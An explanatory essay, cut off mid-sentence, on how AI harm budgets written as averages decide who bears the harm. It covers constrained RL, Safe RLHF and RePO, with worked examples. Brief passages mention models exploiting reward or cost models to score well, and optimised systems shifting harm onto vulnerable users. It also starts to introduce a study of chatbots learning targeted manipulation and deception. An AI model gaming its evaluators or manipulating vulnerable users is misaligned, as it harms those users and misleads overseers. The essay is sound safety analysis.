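# Whose Expected Harm Counts When AI Safety Is Budgeted on Average

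## What a harm budget is and what its average leaves out

A harm budget is the most expected harm that a system may cause over some population and period. AI developers need something like this when a system is useful but sometimes dangerous, such as a chatbot that answers medical questions or a drone that delivers parcels over a town. Eliminating the harm would often mean switching the system off, so the developer sets a tolerable amount and looks for the most useful behaviour that stays within it. Developers usually write this limit as an average. An average gives the total expected harm but not who bears it, so two systems with the same average can expose the people around them to very different risks.

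### The constrained decision process

The standard mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a system learns from numerical feedback on its actions. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes the setup. At each moment the system is in some state, which covers everything about the situation that matters for what comes next, and it takes an action. A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Each action is then assigned two numbers, a reward representing usefulness and a cost representing harm.

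Both numbers depend partly on luck, so the method uses expectations. An expectation is the average of all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A one-in-ten chance of injuring one person counts as 0.1 expected injuries, although that person will either be injured or not.

Put these parts together and the result is a constrained Markov decision process ("Markov" because the next state depends only on the present state and action). The problem to solve fits on a line:

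maximise expected reward, subject to expected cost ≤ d

Here d is the harm budget, in the same units as the cost. The condition on the right requires expected cost, taken over all users, situations and chance events together, to stay within d. The usual reference for the framework is Eitan Altman's 1999 book, which its publisher, Routledge, describes as treating a single controller with several objectives, such as low delay and high throughput. The framework is still in everyday use. For example, *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from the same problem, with a different letter for the threshold. Wachi and colleagues count seven common ways of writing a safety constraint and call this one of the most popular, largely because expected cost has the same mathematical form as expected reward, so techniques for one carry over to the other.

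With a language model, the prompt serves as the state and the response as the action. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) cap the expected cost over prompts and responses, and note that their objective enforces safety "in expectation (not per-sample)". They argue that a limit on every response would make the optimisation brittle. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had also settled for a limit on the average, after starting with one on every response.

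### One average over three things

That single expectation averages over people, situations and chance. For a system with many users, each person's share of the use is multiplied by how often that person is in each kind of situation and by the harm expected there, and the results are added up. The total can be low because expected harm is low everywhere, or because the few very high values have small weights.

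Of the three, people are the easiest to leave out. The formula that Pandit and colleagues use has no symbol for a person. A prompt carries some trace of who wrote it and why, but two prompts from one desperate user count the same in the average as two prompts from different users.

*Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026) states the problem clearly for averages taken over scenarios. Its cost is 1 if a plan breaks a rule and 0 if it does not, so the limit on average cost caps the share of plans that break a rule at 5 percent across all scenarios combined. A policy can meet that cap even if it often breaks the rules in a hard scenario, as long as it follows them in the easy ones. With twenty equally common scenarios, it could break the rules every time in one and never in the other nineteen.

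Harm still varies by chance even when the person and the situation stay fixed. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares learning methods on simulated robots with a cost budget for each episode (one complete run of the task). On the Ant task, two methods exceed their budgets by the same average amount, about 2.2 units per episode. One method goes over in 18 percent of episodes, by about 12 units each time, while the other goes over in 36 percent, by about 6.

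Whether an event counts as a situation or as chance can depend on what the controller can detect. A failing sensor counts as chance unless the controller can detect the fault, in which case it is a situation.

### Three policies, one budget

Suppose a system serves 1,000 users a day and is allowed to cause one serious harm a day in expectation. Three policies use that budget in different ways.

The even policy gives each user a 0.001 probability of harm, independently of the others. The few-users policy gives ten users an independent 0.1 probability of harm each and the remaining 990 none. The rare-day policy harms every user on one day in 1,000 and nobody on the other days.

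| | Even policy | Few-users policy | Rare-day policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harms a day | 1,000 × 0.001 = 1 | 10 × 0.1 = 1 | 0.001 × 1,000 = 1 |
| One user's risk on a given day | 0.001 for all | 0.1 for ten, 0 for 990 | 0.001 for all |
| Days with no harm | 37% | 35% | 99.9% |
| Days with two or more harms | 26% | 26% | 0.1% |
| Bad days | six or more harms on about one day in 1,700 | never more than ten harms | 1,000 harms on one day in 1,000 |

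All three have exactly the same expected harm, so a limit of one expected harm a day allows them all and gives no reason to prefer one over another.

The second row of the table shows each user's individual risk, which is that person's probability of suffering harm before anyone knows the outcome. This separates the few-users policy from the other two. An operator who saw only the number of harms per day would struggle to tell the few-users policy from the even one. But if the same ten people carry the risk every day, each of them has a 96 percent chance of at least one serious harm within thirty days, compared with 3 percent for a user under the even policy.

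Every user faces a risk of 0.001 under both the even policy and the rare-day policy, so individual risk does not distinguish them. They differ in whether the harms happen together. The rare-day policy is also hard to detect from its record, because about 69 years in 100 would pass without any harm.

Researchers who study public dangers such as epidemics and industrial accidents encountered these problems decades ago. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, describe the expected number of deaths as perhaps the most common measure of social risk, but criticize it for reflecting neither unequal risks between people nor the wish to avoid large accidents. They illustrate the second point with two people, one with a 1/2 chance of dying and the other with a 1/4 chance, so the expected number of deaths is 3/4. The probability that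 both die is 1/8 if the risks are independent, 1/4 if the second person dies only when the first does, and zero if the two never die together. Each person's own risk and the expected number of deaths are the same in all three cases.

The decision analyst Ralph Keeney showed that spreading risk evenly does not also guard against disasters. His 1980 article, *Equity and Public Risk*, argues that expected deaths and average risk per person do nothing to promote equity, and that equity conflicts with an aversion to catastrophes. In the version that Bernard and colleagues prove, shifting risk from a more exposed person to a less exposed one always makes the number of deaths more variable when individual risks are independent. Consistent with this, the variance of the daily harm count (a measure of its spread) in the running example is slightly higher under the even policy (0.999) than under the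 few-users policy (0.9). Under the rare-day policy it is 999, because the harms strike together, not because everyone has an equal share. Bernard and colleagues also show that the conflict can vanish when risks are linked. A transfer that evens out two people's risks can make joint deaths rarer, provided it also makes the two less likely to die in the same event.

### Before the outcome and after it

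Economists judge a policy ex ante when they look at people's prospects before the outcome is known, and ex post when they look at what finally happens to those people. *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* makes a similar distinction between the equity of the process that leads to deaths and the equity of the deaths themselves.

*Shared destinies and the measurement of social risk equity* (Gajdos, Weymark and Zoli, 2009) gives two examples in which the standpoints differ. In one, a country of 100 people has two cities of fifty, and a hurricane, if it strikes, is equally likely to destroy either city and kill everyone in it. If x is the chance of a strike, each resident starts with a risk of x/2. The government can spend its whole emergency budget on one city, which reduces the risk there to zero and leaves the other city at x/2, or it can split the money, which gives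 everyone a risk of x/4. Under every plan, the chance that fifty people die is x/2, so the number of deaths could not show which plan the government had chosen. The plans differ only in the risk each resident faces beforehand.

The other example is the opposite case, in which two plans are equal ex ante but differ ex post. Four passengers are on a sinking boat, and the lifeboat is built for two. The skipper can draw lots, in which case exactly two people die, or let all four climb in, with an even chance that the lifeboat sinks and kills them all. Each passenger's risk of death is 1/2 under both plans, and the expected number of deaths is two. But drawing lots always ends with two dead, while sharing the lifeboat ends with four or none.

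The few-users policy resembles the one-city plan, and the rare-day policy resembles the overloaded lifeboat. But if the few-users policy picked its ten users by lot each morning, every user would face a 1/100 chance of selection before the draw and then a 1/10 chance of harm. The overall risk would be 0.001, the same as under the even policy. After the draw, ten people would again face a risk of 0.1. An ex ante judgement must therefore specify a time and who knows what by then. Whether ex ante or ex post considerations should decide a case is morally disputed.

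Although that dispute is unresolved, American law on rocket launches already limits more than average harm. eCFR's *§ 450.101 Safety criteria* caps the expected number of casualties among the general public at 1 in 10,000 per launch, and the risk to any one member of the public at 1 in a million. A launch that uses its whole collective allowance must therefore spread the risk over at least a hundred people. A further provision covers high consequence events, which include incidents that could involve multiple casualties, according to guidance in FAA's *High Consequence Event Protection* (2024). One of three permitted ways to comply is to show that any reasonably foreseeable failure, if it happened, would cause no more than 0.001 expected casualties. In the running example, the average limit allows both the few-users policy and the rare-day policy. A cap on individual risk of, say, 0.01 a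 day would rule out the first, and a cap on the expected harm once something has gone wrong would rule out the second.

### What the average counts, and whom

An expected harm is always per something, and the choice of unit changes the figure. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company estimated that 0.07 percent of users active in a given week showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. As a share of messages, the figure was 0.01 percent. These are estimates of who might be vulnerable, not of harm that the chatbot caused, but the arithmetic is the same. The technology site Gizmodo converted the percentages into about 560,000 people and 1.8 million messages a week. That is roughly three such messages per affected person, when the average user sends more than twenty messages of all kinds, and so the share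 of messages comes out at about a seventh of the share of people. (OpenAI's figures on suicide, 0.15 percent of users and 0.05 percent of messages, do not allow the same comparison, because the message figure also takes in implicit signs.)

Suppose that each of the 1,000 users in the running example sends 20 messages a day. One expected harm a day is then one per 1,000 users, or one per 20,000 messages. The harm is the same, but a limit per user and a limit per message have different effects when usage changes. If the developer holds the rate per message constant and people double their use, the expected harm per user doubles. Someone who sends 200 messages a day carries ten times the usual risk without breaching the per-message limit. Similarly, if a maker of driverless cars halves its injuries per mile but its fleet drives three times as far, it will injure 50% more people.

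Drone regulation has a gap of this sort. Jiang, Blom and Sharpanskykh (2020) found in *Third Party Risk Indicators and Their Use in Safety Regulations* that European and American drone rules take no account of how risk accumulates when many flights a year cross the same population. A resident's yearly risk is 1 minus the product of the chances of escaping harm from each flight. When the risks are small, this is close to their sum, so a hundred flights at 1 in a million each make about 1 in 10,000. The Netherlands avoids this problem around airports and hazardous installations by capping individual risk per year, at 1 in a million.

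The residents in that calculation never asked for a drone. In aviation terms they are third parties, or bystanders, because they have no part in the flight and nothing to gain from it. The operator's own staff are first parties, and those who benefit from the flight are second parties. Who counts as a bystander depends on whose operation is being assessed. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a drone that hits an airliner. The passengers are second parties to the airline, but both they and the airliner's crew are third parties to the drone operator.

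Training averages harm over a collection of prompts, so only people who write prompts can appear in the average as users. The harm measure may still include harm to others. Pandit and colleagues, for instance, label a response unsafe if it contains information that could assist malicious use, whoever the victim might be. But this treats the harm as a property of the response, so no one can calculate or cap the victim's individual risk. The average leaves out even more if the developer in the running example counts only harm to the 1,000 users. If one of them used the system to defraud five strangers a day, the measured total would stay at one harm a day, and the system would still be within its budget.

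## How a limit on average harm decides who bears it

When a limit applies only to average harm, the search for the most useful policy within that limit determines who bears the harm. The best policy takes risks where they produce the most reward relative to the harm they cause. One group of people can therefore bear all the harm the limit allows while everyone else bears none, even though nobody chose that division.

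### The price of harm

Suppose a system can answer each question in two ways. The safe answer earns no reward and does no harm. The permissive answer earns a reward r and carries an expected harm c, both of which depend on the kind of question. The developer wants the highest total reward with a total expected harm of at most d.

The usual method, named after the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange, replaces the limit with a charge of λ units of reward for each unit of expected harm. The quantity to maximise becomes

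total reward − λ × (total expected harm − d)

For any given λ, this is a sum with one term for each question, plus a constant. The best policy can therefore deal with each question on its own and pick the answer with the higher net reward, r − λc. The safe answer has a net reward of zero, so the permissive answer wins when

r / c > λ

The multiplier λ is the amount of reward subtracted for each unit of harm. A policy that maximises net reward takes the harmful option exactly when it gains more than λ in reward per unit of harm.

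With no penalty on harm, the system takes every risk that brings any reward. As the penalty per unit of harm rises, the system drops the questions with the least reward per unit of harm first, and total harm falls. The right penalty is the one at which the remaining harm fits the budget. Setting it this way amounts to ranking all questions by r / c and working down the list until the budget runs out.

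Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, call λ a "shadow price for harmfulness". They prove that, in their version of the problem, expected harm never rises as λ rises, so a simple search finds the right value. In one experiment, they had a small Llama model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest r − λc. The right λ was 0.6. Below that, average harm exceeded the limit, and above it, the answers lost helpfulness in exchange for safety that the limit did not require.

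If an answer affects what happens later, as in a long conversation, r and c must include all later rewards and harms, but the rule stays the same. It depends only on reward and harm, not on who suffers the harm or how much risk that person already carries.

### Two groups and one budget

Suppose a system has 100 users, 90 ordinary and 10 vulnerable. A permissive answer gives an ordinary user a reward of 1 at a 0.01 risk of harm, and a vulnerable user a reward of 4 at a 0.02 risk. The vulnerable users might be seriously ill people asking about their medication, who gain more from a frank answer and suffer more from a wrong one. The total harm budget is 0.2 expected harms.

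If everyone received the permissive answer, the total harm would be 90 × 0.01 + 10 × 0.02 = 1.1, more than five times the budget, so the system has to ration it. The permissive answer yields 1 / 0.01 = 100 units of reward per unit of harm for an ordinary user and 4 / 0.02 = 200 for a vulnerable user. With any penalty between 100 and 200 per unit of harm, only the vulnerable users get the permissive answer. Their combined harm is 10 × 0.02 = 0.2, exactly the budget, and the total reward is 40.

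If the developer also caps each person's risk at 0.002, ordinary users can get the permissive answer a fifth of the time and vulnerable users a tenth of the time. The total harm is still 0.2, but the reward drops to 90 × 0.2 + 10 × 0.4 = 22.

In a third case, the system cannot tell the two groups apart, so it must treat everyone alike, and the budget allows it to give the permissive answer 18 percent of the time.

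| | Ordinary user's risk | Vulnerable user's risk | Total harm | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average limit, groups distinguishable | 0 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 40 |
| Average limit, groups indistinguishable | 0.0018 | 0.0036 | 0.2 | 23.6 |
| Cap of 0.002 on each person's risk | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.2 | 22 |

The first two rows have the same limit and differ only in the information the system has. A system that learns to recognise vulnerable users can earn 70 percent more reward within that limit by moving all the harm onto them. It can do this without a label for vulnerability, as long as something in the prompt predicts a high reward for a frank answer.

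The average limit shifts harm onto vulnerable users only when they also gain enough reward from a permissive answer. If the answer were worth 1 to everybody, giving it to vulnerable users would yield only 50 units of reward per unit of harm. The limit would then protect them completely, while 20 of the 90 ordinary users took the risk. Vulnerable users would bear the risk instead once their reward exceeded 2. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how well the reward is measured. If a reward model overrates answers to people in distress, it will direct the budget towards them by mistake.

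The ten also receive all of the reward if it represents their own benefit, but if it represents something like the company's revenue, they bear the risk for someone else. Whether they are wronged in either case depends on how a harm budget ought to be divided, which the arithmetic does not determine.

### How little the best policy randomises

In this example, the vulnerable group happens to use up the budget exactly. With a budget of 0.3, the system would have 0.1 left over, enough to give ten of the ninety ordinary users the permissive answer. The penalty per unit of harm would then be exactly 100, at which the safe and permissive answers tie for every ordinary user, and the system would have to give the permissive answer to some of them and not others.

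*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post on the theory, gives an example of such a tie. A system starts on the left or on the right. On the right it gains one point of reward and one point of safety. On the left it can stay and gain nothing, or move, which gains a point of reward and loses a point of safety. Average safety must not fall below zero. If three quarters of runs start on the left, never moving earns an average reward of 0.25, and always moving breaks the limit. The best policy moves in a third of the runs that start on the left and earns an average of 0.5. The limit implies a penalty of 1 for each point of safety lost. This makes moving and staying equally good, so the penalty alone cannot determine how often to move.

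But a policy can be optimal with very little of this randomising. The basic result, in Altman's book, is that some optimal policy makes no more random choices than there are constraints. *Constrained Markov decision processes for response-adaptive procedures in clinical trials* (2024) applies this result to assigning patients to treatments. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that, for long-run averages, K limits never require randomising in more than K states. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* extends the idea to problems with infinitely many states.

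With a single average limit, then, some optimal policy randomises in at most one state. In every other state it always does the same thing. If the states are kinds of user, at most one kind gets a mixture of answers, and each of the others always gets the permissive answer or never does. So the all-or-nothing split in the two-group example is typical, and does not come from a peculiar choice of numbers. (Several kinds of user may tie at the price, in which case there are also optimal policies that spread the harm more widely.)

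The limit does not determine how to carry out the mixture either. With the budget of 0.3, the developer could give each ordinary user a one-in-nine chance of the permissive answer on each occasion, or always give it to the same ten ordinary users. *Discounted continuous-time constrained Markov decision processes in Polish spaces* (2012) describes the best policy under N limits as a mixture of N + 1 simpler ones, which suggests a third option of giving the permissive answer to all ninety ordinary users on one day in nine, chosen at random, and to none of them on the other eight. Expected harm and reward are the same in all three cases, just as expected harm was the same for the even, few-users and rare-day policies.

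A developer might dislike the lottery for other reasons. The blog post points out that letting a die decide what each visitor to a website sees raises questions of accountability and explanation. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies* shows that a fixed rota can replace the die when there is one limit on a long-run average, though this changes only how the system chooses when to take the risk, and the same kinds of user still bear it.

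### A softer threshold in language models

Developers of language models usually add another penalty for moving too far from the model they started with, called the reference model. This penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new model's probabilities have shifted from the reference model's, multiplied by a weight β. It helps keep the language fluent and stop training from exploiting flaws in the reward model.

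It also replaces the sharp threshold with a gradual one. Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, derive the best policy for a given price, and Chittepu and colleagues obtain the same formula:

new probability of a response ∝ reference probability × exp((r − λc) / β)

Responses with a higher net reward become more likely, but those with a negative net reward can still occur. As β gets smaller, the policy gets closer to the all-or-nothing rule.

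In the two-group example, suppose the reference model gives each user the permissive answer half the time. With β = 0.1, vulnerable users get it 99.7 percent of the time and ordinary users less than 0.1 percent, which is almost the result without a penalty. With β = 1, vulnerable users get it 24 percent of the time and ordinary users 17 percent. The weight on harm rises to about 259, and the total reward is about 25. A vulnerable user's risk is then 0.0047 and an ordinary user's is 0.0017.

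A strong KL penalty spreads the harm here only because the reference model treated everyone alike. If the reference model already gave one group more permissive answers, the formula would multiply those higher odds and carry the difference into the new model.

### Safe RLHF's move from every response to the average

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. In Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues separated judgements of helpfulness from judgements of harmlessness, which earlier work had combined. Crowdworkers labelled an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then compared pairs of answers, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The researchers used these data to train a reward model and a cost model. The cost model gives unsafe answers a positive number and safe answers a negative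 one.

They originally wanted to maximize expected reward while keeping cost at or below zero for every prompt and every possible response. They set this goal aside because guaranteeing safety for all possible responses was "not straightforward using RL methods". Reinforcement learning samples responses and improves an average, whereas a limit on every response also covers those never sampled.

Their replacement, which *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still treats as the standard constrained objective for language models, limits the average instead. It requires the average harm score plus a constant to be at most zero, so a larger constant makes the limit stricter. Training alternates between improving the model under the current penalty for harm and adjusting that penalty, raising it if the average exceeds the limit and lowering it if the average is below the limit.

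The constant was introduced to control the probability of harmful responses. But an average cost does not determine that probability, particularly when safe answers have negative costs of different sizes. A model can lower its average cost by giving fewer unsafe answers or by making its safe answers even safer.

### Safety compensation

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls the resulting problem safety compensation. In its example, the answer to one prompt has a cost of −10 and the answer to another has a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of zero even though the second answer is unsafe.

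A harmless answer with a negative cost adds to the budget, whereas in the two-group example a harmless answer has a cost of zero and leaves the budget unchanged. If the model makes a refusal more emphatic, lowering its cost from −5 to −10, it makes room for another unsafe answer with a cost of 5. The person who gets that unsafe answer gains nothing from the extra caution shown to someone else.

Liu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B under an average cost limit of zero and tested it on 2,000 prompts with five responses each. The version they judged best had a mean cost of −0.58, just inside the limit, with a spread of 16.70. If the costs were roughly symmetric around the mean, nearly half of the responses would be on the unsafe side of zero. A more cautious version had a mean cost of −9.47 but a lower reward (2.90 against 4.26). The researchers preferred the version near the limit because,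 under an average limit, any unused budget looks like wasted helpfulness.

Peng and colleagues' remedy is to replace each cost C with the rectified cost max(C, 0) before averaging, which leaves positive costs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The costs of −10 and 5 become 0 and 5, which average 2.5, so the model now fails a limit of zero. Since rectified costs are never negative, their average can be zero only if no response is unsafe. This restores the strict goal that Dai and colleagues had given up.

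Rectifying the costs stops negative ones from offsetting positive ones only if it happens before averaging. Pandit and colleagues also use a maximum with zero, but they apply it to the average cost after subtracting the limit. For the costs of −10 and 5, that gives max(−2.5, 0) = 0 and no penalty. Their cost model avoids large negative numbers because its scores run from 0 to 1. Very safe answers can still offset unsafe ones, but each can offset only as much as the limit.

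The algorithm that Peng and colleagues built on this idea, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), works in batches:

1. The model answers a batch of prompts, and the reward and cost models score each answer.
2. The algorithm separates the answers with a cost of zero or less from the unsafe ones.
3. For the safe answers, it trains the model only to be more helpful. For the unsafe ones, it trains for both helpfulness and lower cost, with more weight on cost as the penalty λ grows.
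4. It raises λ in proportion to the batch's average rectified cost, up to a fixed ceiling.

Safe RLHF lowers the penalty on harm again when average harm is well below the limit. In RePO, the penalty λ never falls, and it keeps rising as long as any answer in the batch is unsafe, up to a ceiling (15 in the main experiment). The ceiling is a practical compromise that somewhat weakens RePO's strict goal, because a high enough reward for an unsafe answer can outweigh any finite penalty.

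### What RePO achieved

Peng and colleagues tested RePO on two small models, Alpaca-7B and Llama-3.2-3B. They compared it with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, another method that limits average cost. The table gives the average cost of each model's answers (the limit is zero) and the share of safe answers according to two judges.

| Starting model | Method | Average cost | Safe by cost model | Safe by GPT-4 |
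|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | none | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| | SACPO | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | none | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| | SACPO | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

The Safe RLHF version of Alpaca-7B is far below its limit on average harm, but the same cost model marks 9.4 percent of its answers as unsafe. For the RePO version, the figure is 3.9 percent. By the reward model's scores, RePO also made Alpaca-7B more helpful, while Safe RLHF made it less helpful.

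The cost model that judged these answers was also used to train the models, so some of the improvement could come from learning to score well on it. The GPT-4 column is a useful check. The judge was actually GPT-4o, which scored answers out of ten, and the researchers counted a score above five as safe. The column can't show how much stricter GPT-4o is than the cost model, because it covers different prompts, most of them from four other test sets. On the 100 prompts taken from the same source as the cost model's test, GPT-4o rated 81 percent of Safe RLHF's answers and 94 percent of RePO's as safe, fairly close to the cost model's figures. On prompts about physical safety, the shares were only 22 and 49 percent.

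The comparison also doesn't fully isolate the effect of rectification. For Alpaca-7B, Peng and colleagues used the Safe RLHF team's released model. For Llama, they trained both versions themselves but gave RePO a learning rate two and a half times as high.

Another set of training runs is better evidence that safe answers compensate for unsafe ones in the average. Peng and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B on three sets of prompts, chosen so that the average harm of its answers began above the limit, close to it or below it, and repeated each run five times. When the average began below the limit, nearly half of the answers were unsafe at the start. Because the average already met the limit, Safe RLHF put little pressure on the model to improve them, and about a third of the answers in each batch were still unsafe at the end of training, compared with only a few under RePO.

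I would expect, from the algebra alone, that compensation can occur in a model of any size. How often it does is another matter.

The percentages above come from testing models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on prompts that researchers had collected to provoke unsafe answers. The models were trained by 2024 and are far weaker than current systems. The percentages are not estimates of how often a modern chatbot harms its users.

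They reveal even less about who gets the unsafe answers, because the test data consist of prompts with no record of who wrote them. If 9.4 percent of answers are unsafe, every user might get an unsafe answer about one time in eleven, or a tenth of users might get almost only unsafe answers. Peng and colleagues break their results down by subject, and *Vulnerability Mitigation for Safety-Aligned Language Models via Debiasing* (2025) does the same for several models. These breakdowns show which topics draw unsafe answers, but not whether the same people keep asking about them.

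### The case for averages

The most practical advantage of average limits is that developers can optimise policies under them. Expected reward and expected harm both depend on how often a policy takes each action in each state. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, use this to show that penalising harm in the objective, with the right weight, gives the same optimal value as limiting it directly.

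The argument starts from two harm budgets and the best policy for each. Frequencies can be mixed in any proportion, so some policy achieves any weighted average of the two rewards at the same weighted average of the two harms. The best reward therefore rises with the budget along a curve that never bends upwards. For every point on such a curve, some fixed penalty per unit of harm makes that point maximize reward minus penalty. Mathematicians call this strong duality, and it requires bounded rewards and harms and at least one policy whose harm is strictly below the limit (Slater's condition).

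The two-group example shows what this means in numbers. At a price of λ, the best value of reward minus the charge for harm, with the credit for the budget added back, is

0.2λ + 90 × max(1 − 0.01λ, 0) + 10 × max(4 − 0.02λ, 0)

This is 85 when the multiplier is 50, 40 when it is 150 and 60 when it is 300. Its lowest value, 40, equals the best reward under the limit. A developer can therefore search for one number instead of searching over all policies that meet the limit. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) concludes that constrained problems are no harder than ordinary reinforcement learning, apart from the relatively simple task of finding the multipliers. Paternain and colleagues also show that little is lost when a flexible enough neural network represents the policy.

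An average limit also allows more usefulness for the same expected harm. In the two-group example, the cap on each person's risk yields a reward of 22 with 0.2 expected harms. An average limit could yield the same reward with 0.11 expected harms by giving the permissive answer only to vulnerable users, 55 percent of the time. Choosing the cap therefore means accepting nearly twice as much expected harm for the same usefulness, or much less usefulness for the same harm.

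The limit also bounds the total expected harm, whoever bears it, which a developer can't promise without a limit. But the bound depends on the mix of users staying the same. If a developer sets the penalty on harm at 150 and the number of vulnerable users then doubles to 20, the expected harm doubles to 0.4 even though the policy hasn't changed. Chittepu and colleagues warn that their method may be sensitive to this kind of mismatch between the prompts used to set the penalty and those that arrive later. The bound also depends on the accuracy of the cost model. Pandit and colleagues found that Safe RLHF's cost model gave a high harm score to an answer that only advised someone to call a locksmith.

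Strict limits are harder to optimise. Peng and colleagues write that strong duality is "very likely to fail" for them, since they may not satisfy Slater's condition. In the rectified form, the average of max(C, 0) can equal zero but never fall below it, so no policy is strictly inside the limit. Duality could still hold, because Slater's condition is sufficient for it but not necessary. A developer could also satisfy the condition by allowing a small positive average of rectified cost, provided that some policy stays below that allowance. This would still remove the credit for very safe answers, but it would bring back a shared budget of harm that could fall on anyone.

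Other researchers have tried to avoid this problem. *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) presents a method that tracks the remaining safety budget as the model writes a response and steers the writing so that the response stays within the budget with probability one, without retraining the model. Limits on the worst fraction of cases, such as conditional value at risk, and limits on the whole distribution of harm fall between that guarantee and a limit on the average.

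A cap on each person's risk avoids the difficulty with strict limits. Each person's risk is an expectation, so the cap of 0.002 in the two-group example amounts to a hundred average limits, one for each user. The safe answer keeps every user strictly within these limits, and Paternain and colleagues' theorem allows any finite number of them. Strong duality therefore holds, with a separate Lagrange multiplier for each person, which is 100 for an ordinary user and 200 for a vulnerable one. A single limit requires randomising in at most one state, but under the per-person cap it happens for all hundred users. To enforce such a cap, though, a developer has to know which prompts come from the same person, and the prompt collections in these experiments do not record that.

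## When the harm falls on a few users

Harm is concentrated by person when a small share of a system's users bears a large share of it. A simple measure is the share of expected harm that falls on the 1 percent of users with the highest individual risk, which is ten people in a system with 1,000 users. Those ten bear 1 percent of the expected harm under the even policy and all of it under the few-users policy.

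### Measures of concentration

Economists have long measured how unevenly income is spread, and their methods also work for risk. *Reducing Population-level Inequality Can Improve Demographic Group Fairness* (2024) uses the top 1 percent share to study engagement on Twitter. It also uses the Gini coefficient, which compares every user with every other:

Gini = (sum of the differences in risk over all pairs of users) / (2 × number of users × total risk)

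The sum counts each pair twice. The coefficient is 0 when everyone faces the same risk, and close to 1 when one person in a large population faces all of it. Under the few-users policy, 10 × 990 pairs differ by 0.1, so the sum is 1,980, the divisor is 2,000 and the coefficient is 0.99. In the two-group example, the coefficient is 0.9 when the average limit puts all the harm on the ten vulnerable users, and 0.08 when the system can't tell the groups apart.

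Neither measure requires information about users' age, language or health, so both can reveal a concentration that nobody thought to look for. But both measures are relative. If the risk to the ten exposed users fell from 0.1 to 0.0005, the coefficient would still be 0.99, although everyone would be safer than under the even policy. The risk to the most exposed users therefore has to be reported as well.

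*Distribution-Free Statistical Dispersion Control for Societal Applications* (2023) applies the Gini coefficient to losses and also describes the Atkinson index, which has an adjustable parameter for aversion to inequality. Raising that parameter gives more weight to the lowest values in the distribution. These belong to the poorest people when the index measures income but to the safest people when it measures harm, so applying it to harm requires care.

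A developer also has to estimate risk from recorded harms, because nobody can observe risk directly. If only one harm occurs in a day, the developer cannot tell the even policy from the few-users policy using that day's data, because one person bears all of the day's harm under either. The developer can tell them apart with a hundred days of data, provided the same ten people carry the risk throughout.

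| | Even policy | Few-users policy |
|---|---|---|
| Share of expected harm on the most exposed 1 percent | 1% | 100% |
| Gini coefficient of individual risk | 0 | 0.99 |
| Expected harms in 100 days | 100 | 100 |
| People harmed in 100 days | about 95 | at most 10 |
| Share of recorded harms on the most harmed 1 percent | about 15% | 100% |
| Gini coefficient of recorded harms | about 0.91 | 0.99 |

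Recorded harms make the even policy look far more concentrated than it is. Over the hundred days, four or five people are harmed twice by chance and about 900 are not harmed at all, so the Gini coefficient is almost as high as under the few-users policy. A better test is to rank users by the harms they suffer in one period and then count the harms to the same users in the next. The ten most harmed users from the first hundred days would suffer about 1 percent of the harms in the second hundred under the even policy, and 100 percent under the few-users policy.

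An operator who can link harms to people may not have to wait that long. If ten people share all the risk equally, the chance that ten successive harms fall on ten different people is about 1 in 2,800, compared with about 96 percent under the even policy.

Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, show that a company can make this link without anyone reading the conversations. The researchers, from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, used automated classifiers to detect emotional cues such as loneliness, dependence or pet names, and tied the results to internal user identifiers. The study covered about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. For most of them, most of the classifiers flagged fewer than 1 percent of conversations, if any. In the top tenth, the classifiers flagged conversations regularly, and for a few people they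 flagged more than half.

Those figures measure emotional content rather than harm, and they come from people selected for heavy use. A companion trial measured well-being directly in 981 people who used ChatGPT for 28 days. The heaviest users became more emotionally dependent on it and socialised less with other people. But participants chose how long to use it, so heavy use may be a result of these difficulties as well as a cause.

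### Targeting 2 percent of users

The experiments on Safe RLHF and RePO set an explicit limit on average harm but kept no record of users. Research on individual users and vulnerable groups has mostly examined systems with no such stated limit. It can therefore show that harm or exposure is concentrated even when the average is good, but not that an average limit caused the concentration.

The closest thing to a few-users policy that arose in training comes from Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They studied what happens when a developer trains a chatbot on ratings from its own users instead of paid annotators. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training, and repeated this cycle:

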